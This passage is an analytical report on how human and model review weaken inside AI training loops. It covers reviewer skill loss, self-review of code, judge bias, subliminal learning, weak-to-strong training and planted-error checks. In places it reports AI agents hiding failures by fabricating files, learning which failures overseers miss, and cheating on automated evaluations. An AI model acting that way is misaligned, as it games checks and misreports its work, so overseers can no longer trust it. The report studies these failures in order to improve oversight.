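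| She has lost skill and relies on the model | Unchanged | Less accurate, with scattered errors | Lower for both |
| Her standard has moved towards the model's | Unchanged | Less accurate, with the same errors as the model | Lower for both, mainly for errors she now shares |

Real cases will often combine several rows. A better model usually makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to find, so the first two changes can easily occur together. A reviewer may also come to agree with a model that is right, which makes her own answers more accurate. About a hundred items with known answers would be enough to tell 95% accuracy from 82%, but not to detect a decline of two or three percentage points.

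There may be no answer key for the value of a research idea or the quality of an essay. The developer can still give the reviewer old items again to see whether her verdicts have changed, and ask people who haven't worked with the model to judge the same items. If her verdicts have moved towards the model's and theirs have not, the model has probably influenced her. The developer can't tell from measures of agreement whether her new standard is worse than her old one, because that depends on what makes an essay good.

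## The combined argument: weakening review inside a training loop

Reviewers still give verdicts when their standards have moved towards a model's or when they no longer have time to check its output, and a developer may train the next model on those verdicts. The argument that this makes models worse has four premises.

1. Later models learn substantially from earlier models' output.
2. Where no outside check exists, human review is the main correction.
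3. Reviewers become less able to tell right from wrong as people use models more and as models improve.
4. Nothing else makes up for the lost correction.

If all four premises are true, the training signal degrades over the generations. But they have to be true of the same kind of work. The conclusion doesn't follow if maintainers skim code while tests catch the errors, or if reviewers misjudge essays that developers hardly use for training.

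### A reviewer who slowly gets worse

In the simple model of review and forgetting, a reviewer accepts correct items with chance $a$ and wrong ones with chance $b$. Each retraining loses a share $m$ of the correct behaviour, and the correct share of fresh output reaches a steady state $q^*$. Suppose $a$ stays at 0.9 and $m$ at 0.1 while $b$ rises slowly enough for the output to reach the steady state for each new value of $b$.

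| False acceptance rate $b$ | Correct share of fresh output | Share the reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 81% |

The approval rate stays the same because two changes cancel out. The reviewer passes more of the wrong items, but there are also fewer correct items, which she passes more readily. Putting the steady state into the formula for the approval rate gives

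$$q^*a+(1-q^*)b=(1-m)a=0.81$$

and $b$ drops out. A developer who tracks only approvals would see a flat line while the correct share fell from 85% to 10%. Once $b$ passed 0.81, the point of total decline, the approval rate would climb towards $b$, which could look like an improvement.

If the reviewer instead gets worse quickly, with $b$ rising from 0.3 by 0.05 in every generation, $b$ reaches 0.8 after ten generations. By then the approval rate has risen to almost 87%, and 62% of the output is still correct. That is far above the steady state of 10% because errors take time to build up. If $b$ then stays at 0.8, the correct share falls to about 39% after another ten generations.

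Apart from the rising $b$, this example keeps the assumptions of the simple model and uses no fresh human data. It therefore holds $a$ constant, although a reviewer who stops reading will probably approve more correct items as well as more wrong ones. With $a=0.95$ and $b=0.7$, the steady state is 62% instead of 55%. The example shows that the four premises could produce a large and nearly invisible decline, but the numbers are not a forecast for any real model.

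### How much models depend on other models and on reviewers

The first premise is well supported for code and for the stages after pretraining. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. The premise is easier to dispute for pretraining, where much of the synthetic text is rephrased human writing and developers can keep the text they collected before chatbots existed.

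Text written by people can also contain a model's answers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article about them without its help. An AI-text detector would not flag the article, even though the choice of films came from the model.

Old human text also can't supply new facts. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) fine-tuned a small language model for ten generations on sentences about where 2,000 fictional people lived. In one version, each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, and 30% of each training set was fresh. Models that continued from their predecessor's weights copied outdated statements, giving a former city for 21% of the people, compared with at most 3% when all the text was fresh.

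Critics of the second premise can point out that some developers, such as DeepSeek, already use very little human review. If people do so little of the correcting, their loss of skill might not matter much. But each remaining human annotation influences far more training than a single label used to.

Li and colleagues give a more basic reason why people, or some other outside source, are still necessary. Suppose two situations leave identical records, but the output is right in one and wrong in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one of them, and adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. In their example, an invented reference in a bibliography can look exactly like a real one, and telling them apart requires a search of the literature.

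The same limit applies to people. A maintainer who reads only the code of the leap-day fix can't tell that the renewal date is wrong, because the shop's terms are not in the code. She has to know the terms or look them up. The result also concerns certainty, and a monitor can usually be right without being certain. For example, it can accept all references of a certain kind if nearly all of them are real. The second premise is therefore most convincing where a reviewer has information that the model lacks, and a loss of knowledge does the most damage there.

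Work can also go unchecked when an outside check exists but nobody makes it. Li and colleagues cite a finding that early in 2026 about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist. Anyone could have caught these errors with a search, but a developer who trained on those papers would depend on their authors and editors having done one.

### When training rewards tired approval

The evidence for the third premise is stronger on output getting harder to judge than on established reviewers losing skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects the two in a feedback loop.

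An agent working on a long task produces plans, actions and requests for permission faster than a person can follow. The user who is supposed to supervise it gets tired or loses track and begins to approve whatever reads fluently. If the developer treats these approvals as successes in training, the model learns to produce what a tired or confused user approves, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. This output gives the user less reason to think carefully, so her next approvals are even less reliable.

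This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval and approval no longer depends on careful judgement. Mitchell and colleagues add that a model may learn which failures overseers tend to miss. They cite research in which agents hid failures, for example by fabricating files.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues covered half of this loop, because training changed the output but the reviewers stayed the same. Mitchell and colleagues add the other half, in which the output changes the reviewers. They call the loop "potential" and do not test it in their position paper. It is also unclear how often developers train on approvals of this kind, though some do train on merged code.

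Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people assess the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and that better reasoning can make some failures more common, such as calls to tools that don't exist.

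The difference between judging a result and following a plan is a good point against adaptation, but the other evidence is weaker. Users' own reports of losing focus, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity while people used a language model, don't show that people fail to adapt over several years. The experiment with greenhouse gas figures, where a run of errors did not make people more careful, gives some support, but it was a single short task.

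Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs for overseers, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that a person has to think critically to use an explanation, and that a wrong one can mislead her further. A better interface also can't prevent the fatigue of approving requests all day, which depends on how an employer organises the work.

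This reply works better against explanations than against tools that show evidence. A maintainer who sees the shop's terms next to the code can compare two dates without trusting the agent's account of what it did. Such tools could lower $b$ even for a reviewer whose skills have declined, if she looks at them.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the claim that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. People's preferences guide alignment, and if those people judge badly, training can reward the behaviour that weakened their judgement.

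### What could make up the loss

Fresh human data are the most obvious answer to the fourth premise. Suppose that in the simple model a tenth of every training set is new human work, all of it correct. If $q'$ is the correct share of the model output that passes review, the next model's correct share is

$$q_{\text{next}}=(1-m)\,(0.9\,q'+0.1)$$

At $b=0.8$ the output now settles at 59% correct instead of 10%. Even at $b=0.9$, where the reviewer's verdicts carry no information, it settles at 47%. A modest supply of good human data prevents the worst outcome, but accuracy is still well below the 86% that the same supply would give at $b=0.3$. This works only if people keep producing correct work without copying it from a model, and several researchers have modelled whether they would.

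#### Why people might stop finding things out

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models people who can learn from the full range of knowledge or pay less for an AI's answers, which stay close to the centre of that range. In the default simulation, a 20% discount on the AI's answers left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. But people in the model can also seek out rare knowledge if they realise it is valuable, so whether knowledge narrows depends on how well they can judge the value of something they rarely see.

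*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Working on a case produces both, and the general part adds to a stock that everyone shares. When an AI agent gives good advice on individual cases, people have less reason to do this work themselves. They do less of it, and the shared stock shrinks because old knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. With less general knowledge to build on, people have even less reason to do the work.

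In their model, whether the stock can disappear depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon$, which is the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. When the stock $X$ is very small, maintaining it takes effort in proportion to $X^2$, but people choose to make an effort in proportion to

$$X^{\varepsilon/2}$$

If $\varepsilon=6$, halving the stock cuts effort to an eighth of its earlier level, but maintaining the smaller stock takes a quarter, so the stock keeps falling. If $\varepsilon=2$, effort falls only to half, which is more than the quarter needed, and the stock recovers. The boundary between these cases is $\varepsilon=4$. When $\varepsilon$ is above 4, a stock that is too small shrinks to nothing, and if AI advice is accurate enough, the stock collapses from any starting point. When $\varepsilon$ is below 4, more accurate advice lowers the long-run stock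 but doesn't destroy it.

An elasticity above 4 means that people react strongly, cutting their effort by more than 4% when its reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less elastic. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of this work, argues that summaries often omit the elasticity condition and present collapse as a prediction. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every cohort in the model is identical and that generations don't overlap, which leaves out older people who can pass on what they know.

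Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI-generated data that add to general knowledge without human effort. As long as such data can't fully replace that effort, the main results hold, but some general knowledge survives even in the collapsed state.

#### When it pays to check

Le's model has people choose between finding a fact out and asking a model. Being right is worth 1, and finding out costs $c$ and always gives the right answer, so people who find out end up with $1-c$. Asking costs nothing and is right as often as the model is. As long as the model's accuracy is above $1-c$, asking pays better. More people ask, fewer write down anything they found out themselves, and the next model is less accurate. This stops when the model's accuracy has fallen to

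$$1-c$$

With $c=0.3$, the AI model ends up 70% accurate, and people are on average no better off than if it didn't exist. The anthropologist Alan Rogers found the same paradox in 1988 for people who copy one another. Some people do gain in Le's model if the effort of finding out varies from person to person.

Le then adds people who check the model's answer at a cost $c_v$ and find out for themselves if it is wrong. If $c_v$ is below $c(1-c)$, which is 0.21 here, checking can survive and the model's accuracy settles at

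$$1-\frac{c_v}{1-c}$$

as long as checkers can supply enough correct text to sustain it. At a checking cost of 0.05 this is 93%. If reviewers lost skill and checking came to cost 0.15, it would be 79%, and at 0.21 it would be back to 70%. Cheap checking is therefore a stable way out of the paradox, and skill helps to keep it cheap. But Le's checkers never make mistakes, so the model covers reviewers who need more time and not reviewers who approve wrong answers. Le derived these results and simulated them but did not test them with trained models or real users.

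*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) also simulates people and an AI that learn from one another, using agents it calls "highly simplistic". According to Le, the paradox also disappears in these simulations when people can reject a bad answer and learn for themselves.

#### A model with human skill in it

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, come closer to the combined argument. They model how human skill, model skill, the demand for AI answers, and the size and quality of a shared archive change together. In their worst case, AI writes most new material and people learn more from AI than from the archive. Human skill, model skill and archive quality then decline, and each decline worsens the others.

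In another simulation, a stricter gate for AI material prevents this. But in that simulation people also contribute at five times their worst-case rate, and AI at three fifths of its worst-case rate, so the gate may not be the only reason. The gate also responds to the AI's true accuracy, as if moderators could always see it.

Their model has a similar gap in training from human feedback, which raises the model's skill $\theta$ in proportion to

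$$\frac{Q}{Q+Q_{1/2}}\,(\theta_{\max}-\theta)$$

where $Q$ is the number of questions people ask, $Q_{1/2}$ is the number at which feedback has half its full effect, and $\theta_{\max}$ is the highest possible skill. Human skill does not appear in this term. Less skilled people ask more questions, so their feedback improves the model faster. With strong enough feedback, the model in one simulation keeps improving while the archive gets worse. This result can't count against the third premise, because the equations leave out any fall in the quality of feedback.

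Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted part of their model to Wikipedia and concluded that AI contributions had risen since ChatGPT appeared. They used page views to represent demand for AI answers, so their result is weak evidence about who wrote the new pages.

### The objection that models keep improving

The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, while developers trained on large amounts of synthetic data and programmers merged a lot of AI-written code. If training signals were getting worse over that period, one might have expected models to get worse too.

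This is good evidence against a general collapse. A model that had lost much of its knowledge, or had learned mostly errors, would probably do badly on the benchmarks. It also shows that other improvements have outweighed any harm weaker review has done to the measured abilities.

It provides much less evidence about work without outside checks. Most benchmarks need an answer key or an automatic test to score answers, and developers can use the same kinds of check in training. The simple model shows how results could diverge. Suppose better training halves the loss $m$ from 0.1 to 0.05, while $b$ doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

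| Kind of task | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect outside check ($b=0$) | 90% | 95% |
| Human review only | 85% | 85% |
| Human review only, if $b$ had stayed at 0.3 | 85% | 92.5% |

Benchmark scores would rise, and nobody would see performance fall on any task. But weaker review would have prevented 7.5 percentage points of improvement on the tasks that depend on it. To measure that loss, someone would have to determine what counts as good work on those tasks without relying on the same reviewers.

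Abilities learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other tasks. A model that has become better at reading contracts for a test with known answers will probably read other contracts better too. Progress on benchmarks therefore makes a decline elsewhere less likely. But a model can't learn this way which of two acceptable essays people would prefer after careful thought, or learn a fact that nobody has written down.

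### How fast skills and models change

Developers released the models that scored 150 and 167 on Epoch AI's index about thirteen months apart, with smaller updates in between. The causes of weaker review take effect at very different speeds compared with that pace.

Reviewers' effort and attention can change well within one generation of models. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, people gave up on more problems after using an AI assistant for about ten minutes. Each new model's output is also harder to review, so reviewers' ability relative to the task can fall as fast as models improve. Researchers know much less about how fast professionals lose established skills by relying on AI, because few studies follow the same people for months or years.

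Staff turnover can raise $b$ even if nobody loses skill. Suppose that experienced reviewers accept 30% of wrong items, and that newcomers who never learned the work without AI accept 60%. If newcomers replace a fifth of the team every year, they make up about two thirds of it after five years. The average $b$ is then about 0.5, and the steady state falls from 85% to about 77%. This would happen more slowly if experienced reviewers trained the newcomers, which is Robbins's point about overlapping generations.

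If a new generation is trained every year, there are only five rounds of training on the newcomers' verdicts in five years. With an update every three months there are twenty, which gives errors more chances to build up, although a small update may also lose less of what the previous model knew. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, studies the effect of update speed when an AI learns from people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. In their model, some ways of weighting the training data reliably improve what people learn across a broad range of settings, but only if the AI updates slowly enough. The model is about beliefs, not skills, but it gives a separate reason to expect fast release cycles to be riskier.

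### Experiments on parts of the loop

Researchers have tested the parts of this loop one or two at a time. Yi and colleagues filtered training data over dozens of generations, but their reviewers were programs that never changed. Wen and colleagues used human reviewers but compared only the output before and after training. Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on people's answers and showed that it changed other people's judgement, but did not train another classifier on those people's answers.

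None of these experiments tests the whole loop, in which the same people review several generations of a model, each trained on their verdicts about the one before. Such an experiment would need tasks with known answers hidden from both the model and the reviewers, so that the researchers could measure $a$, $b$ and $q$ in every generation. It would also need a second group of reviewers who regularly worked without the model. Using small models would keep training costs low, and a few weeks might be enough to detect a loss of effort or attention. Testing whether skills fade would probably take many months of paid work by the same reviewers.

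## Replacing human reviewers with models

If people can't keep up with what models produce, developers can have models review it instead. Models don't get tired after many reviews, and each new version may be able to handle harder output. Many developers already rely on model reviewers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model chooses the preferred answers. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) cites GitHub's count of 60 million code reviews by its Copilot assistant.

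Much depends on which model does the reviewing. In self-review, the model that produced the output, or a closely related one, filters it. A developer can also use an unrelated model, which may make different mistakes, or let people decide with a model's help.

### Code models that select their own training data

Song and colleagues tested self-review on four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. They compared five policies.

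- No review: every program went into training.
- Compiling: a program passed if Python could compile it, which checks its grammar but not its results.
- Fixed rules: a program passed if it was long enough and not too repetitive.
- Self-review by probability: the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the quarter that it found most probable.
- Self-review by score: the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the quarter for which it most favoured the word "good" over "bad".

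The table shows the share of the 164 short programming tasks in the HumanEval+ test that each model solved before the first round and after the fifth.

| Model | Start | No review | Compiling | Fixed rules | Self-review, probability | Self-review, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
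| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 15.9% |

Every model scored lower at the end than at the start, whichever policy was used. Self-review by score gave the best results for three of the four models, so the experiment is not simple evidence against it. But on MBPP+, a second set of basic problems, it was best for none of them, and two models did best with no review.

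These rankings are probably not reliable. For SantaCoder, self-review by score beat no review by about five problems out of 164. The researchers also reversed some of the compiling filter's verdicts at random. Qwen2.5-Coder kept 23% of its original HumanEval score with no reversals, 4% with 5% reversed and 26% with 20% reversed. A filter is unlikely to improve when a fifth of its verdicts are wrong, so differences of this size may be due to chance. Chance may also explain why the model kept 18% of its score when 5% of the training data was fresh, verified code, compared with 25% without the fresh code.

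In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 33.4% of unreviewed programs passed a check that ran them, compared with 32.0% of the programs that self-review accepted and 89.8% of those that the compiling filter accepted. Self-review was therefore no better than random selection at finding working code. The check is lenient, though. In a longer run with SantaCoder, 89.4% of the compiled programs passed it, but only 11.4% ran without an error. Most of the others stopped because a library was missing.

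Song and colleagues consider self-review by score the clearest failure. They report that the model's acceptance scores rose while its benchmark results fell, which they call rubber-stamping, though the paper does not tabulate the scores. The model gave higher scores to worse programs, but it did not accept a larger share of them because the filter always kept the top quarter. With self-review by probability, the pass rate on SantaCoder rose from 16.7% in the first round to 23.5% in the fifth, while the share of MBPP+ problems solved fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. On StarCoder2, the pass rate hardly changed, but performance still fell.

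The paper calls the compiling filter and the fixed rules "human-style" review because they do not change with the model. Both are automatic, and no person reviewed any of the code. Both would probably accept the leap-day fix, which compiles but sets the wrong date. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have done better than self-review. It also tested a weak kind of self-review, in which a small model compared two words. A current model that runs the program and reads the specification should be a better reviewer.

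### When self-review becomes no review

Song and colleagues also prove when self-review has no effect. Let $p(c\mid x)$ be the chance that the model writes program $c$ for task $x$. Suppose the reviewer accepts everything the model is likely to write for that task with the same chance $\kappa(x)$. The accepted programs then have the distribution

$$\frac{p(c\mid x)\,\kappa(x)}{\sum_{c'}p(c'\mid x)\,\kappa(x)}=p(c\mid x)$$

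Because $\kappa(x)$ cancels, the next model learns from the same distribution as it would without review. This corresponds to $a=b$ in the simple model of review and forgetting.

The algebra applies equally to a maintainer who merges everything. Self-review is more exposed to the problem because the reviewer changes along with the writer. A compiler still rejects broken code no matter how much of it a model writes, but a model trained on its own broken code may come to score that code as normal. The theorem assumes this change has happened without proving that it must. A filter that always keeps the top quarter never quite meets the theorem's condition, though its ranking can become unrelated to correctness.

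A second result gives the conditions under which a reviewing model is safe to use. Suppose its chance of accepting a program never differs by more than $\varepsilon$ from that of a fixed outside reviewer, who accepts at least a share $z_0$ of the output. The differences between the two accepted distributions then add up to at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{z_0}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $z_0=0.5$ this is 0.2, so at most a tenth of the training data would be different. If the output gets worse and the outside reviewer would accept only 10% of it, up to half of the data could be different. A reviewing model can therefore become inadequate without changing, because the same small errors can affect a larger share of the training data when good output is rare.

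### Do models prefer their own output?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own text. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answer higher may have given the better answer.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies with a control group of matched outputs. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. An unsure judge makes mistakes, and those that happen to favour its own answer look like bias. Half of the reported effects lost statistical significance, but some evidence of bias remained. Earlier warnings about self-preference were therefore probably too strong. This is only partly reassuring for training data, because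 a judge that guesses on hard items lets errors through even if it is unbiased.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that telling a model judge whether a text is its own or another's can bias the verdict in either direction. Developers can avoid this by hiding the author. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. This is harder to fix, because switching to a different model would not remove a preference that all the candidates share. If reviewers accept model-like prose more readily than human prose, the share of human prose in the training data will shrink with each generation.

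A developer may train a student model on a teacher's output and then use the teacher, or a related model, to grade the student. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour students related to them in this way, especially smaller students. The bias is hard to detect, particularly on subjective questions, so a developer could mistake a student's growing resemblance to its judge for progress.

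Adding an unrelated model as a second reviewer helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If two models each accept 30% of wrong items and their errors are independent, only 9% of wrong items get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% get past both. Models from competing developers are trained on much of the same web text and on one another's output, so assuming independent errors would be optimistic.

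### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reviewer who reads one item at a time can reject an item only for problems she can recognise in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on those numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats.

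Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. They did not find it when teacher and student came from different base models. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer trains a model on the output of another model built from the same base.

The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's parameters have less to worry about. The results from OpenAI's models can't show whether LoRA is the cause, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

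Filtering can remove a story about cats, a wrong sum or a program that fails its tests, but it can't reliably remove a pattern spread over thousands of number lists that each look ordinary. A human reviewer would do no better at this than a model. The developer can instead discard everything the teacher model wrote, choose an unrelated teacher, or test the student model afterwards, though testing works only if somebody knows which trait to look for.

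### People and models checking together

The best evidence for involving models in review comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI that searches the web, selects quotations and judges whether a sentence is accurate. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, taking the majority verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. For sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, they used people's majority verdict instead.

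| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people on the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence on the uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall but still improved the result. On the 280 uncertain sentences, people were 71.3% accurate and the AI was 60.5% accurate. The researchers picked the confidence threshold that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones.

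In a separate comparison on the uncertain sentences, individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3% when people saw the AI's search results and quotations. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they went along with its mistakes, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve. An assistant that supplies only evidence leaves the judging to the person, which also seems to preserve skill.

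Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of raters. With practice, the raters' unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence now made them less accurate. A developer would have to keep checking whether the assistance still helps raters.

There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. First, people help only while they are more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence is low. If their accuracy on those sentences fell by 11 points, through lost skill or lost effort, unaided people would no longer have an advantage. Second, people never see the AI's confident errors. By the reported percentages, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, roughly 125 of them with high confidence. Those 125 make up about three quarters of the remaining errors even in the best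 arrangement.

### Training a model that is stronger than its supervisor

Weak-to-strong training addresses cases where people are worse than the model at every task. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested it using small models in place of human supervisors. A model at the level of GPT-2 labelled examples, and the researchers fine-tuned the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistaken ones. GPT-4 performed better than its supervisor. With an extra training term that favoured confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

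They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, and the strong model reaches 75% accuracy when trained on the supervisor's labels but would have reached 90% if trained on correct labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

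Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels can work because the model has already learned a lot in pretraining, and the labels may be enough to bring that knowledge out. As with reviewers' mistakes, random errors do less harm than consistent ones, such as always accepting 1 March as the renewal date.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe one of the two leading approaches as training on easier tasks and hoping that the result carries over to harder ones. They also point out that nobody can confirm that it does on tasks that nobody can evaluate. The PGR has the same limitation, since calculating it requires correct labels. Meanwhile, AI agents have begun to do this kind of research themselves.

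### Automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had such agents try to reduce ten faults for which public tests exist, including sycophancy, deception and made-up claims. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and used the score to plan the next attempt. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

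The best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large, and it mostly held up in automated conversations designed to provoke the fault. The models largely kept their general abilities. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also submitted ideas for seven of the faults, after up to eight hours' work each. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

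The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the maximum of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Still, the comparison shows that agents can search through methods on a scale that people can't match, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 that the researchers received.

One experiment used a current form of weak-to-strong training, in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are close in capability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, so the result provides little evidence about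 supervising a far stronger model.

The audit also determined what counted as an improvement, which is the part of the work that matters most here. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that people can already measure. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. But Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so this was partly self-review, and the 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

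### Who certifies the reviewing model?

The developer has to test a reviewing model the same way as a human reviewer, using output from the model under review for which somebody has independently established the correct verdicts. With 400 wrong items, the developer can estimate a false acceptance rate of 10% to within about 3 percentage points, so a few careful experts could prepare the test while the reviewing model handled millions of other items. But the estimate holds only for the kinds of error in the sample, and the developer has to repeat the test when either model changes.

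If a developer has no independent verdicts to check a model reviewer against, it may ask another model to certify the reviewer, but then it needs a reason to trust the second model. Bowkis and colleagues examine such a chain, in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. If each link independently had a 95% chance of being right, ten links would all be right only about 60% of the time.

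The links, and the pieces of evidence within each link, are unlikely to be independent. Suppose each of ten studies would wrongly clear an unsafe model 30% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, all ten would clear it about six times in a million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and would clear the model whenever it is false, the chance that all ten clear it is at least 10%. Treating the studies as independent can therefore produce far too much confidence in their combined conclusion, even if no individual study contains a mistake.

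Bowkis and colleagues also expect people to find agents' errors harder to catch than human errors. Training agents on reviewers' approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss, and agents make some mistakes that would not occur to a person. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Their argument does not assume that agents deliberately sabotage the work. They argue for this effect but do not measure it, and they are concerned with judgements about whether an AI is safe. A wrong approval there may cause harm before anyone can correct it, whereas errors in ordinary code can be fixed after users complain.

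In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe five levels of training with less and less human involvement. At the last level, which they present as an ideal, the model, its tasks and its rewards develop together. They warn that models and evaluators may then adapt to one another while performance measured by independent criteria stops improving or declines. Even at that level, they expect people to provide objectives and independent audits.

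### When the target is a human judgement

For some tasks, the ground truth is what people would think after careful consideration. For example, no compiler can establish which of two replies to a grieving customer is kinder. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than any AI on questions of human preference. This is slightly overstated, because a rater who has only ten seconds and likes flattery may choose a reply she wouldn't prefer on reflection. A model that has learned from many careful judgements could predict her considered view better than her quick choice does.

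Such a model still depends on judgements that people have already made. Jain and colleagues point out that values change and that new situations arise on which nobody has yet been consulted. If a reviewing model predicts people's considered yes-or-no verdicts with 95% accuracy, and people then change their minds on a tenth of the questions, its accuracy falls to about 86%. A developer who tests it only on the old verdicts would still measure 95% and miss the decline.

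Asking people again would reveal the change. But if their standards have moved towards the models' in the meantime, the developer would have to decide which set of verdicts to trust, and couldn't use a model trained on either set to make that decision.

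## Detecting the loss and keeping outside references

When reviewers and models have become similar, a developer can tell which is right only by checking them against a source that neither has influenced. The developer needs items with known answers to test reviewers, and text, tests and facts from outside the training loop to keep models accurate.

### Planting errors in a reviewer's work

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's false acceptance rate is to plant known errors in her ordinary work and count how many she accepts. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that an employer could respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. The developer has to remove the canaries afterwards, or the ones the reviewer missed will end up in the training data.

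*EduPanel* (2026) tried this on experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In the simple model of review and forgetting, these rates correspond to $b=0.56$ and $a=0.9$, which give a steady state of about 74% correct output at $m=0.1$. The rate of objections to correct ratings matters too, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

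A handful of planted errors can't show whether a reviewer is getting worse, because chance has too much influence. To detect a rise in the false acceptance rate from $b_1$ to $b_2$ between two periods, the developer needs

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar b(1-\bar b)}+0.84\sqrt{b_1(1-b_1)+b_2(1-b_2)}\right)^2}{(b_2-b_1)^2}$$

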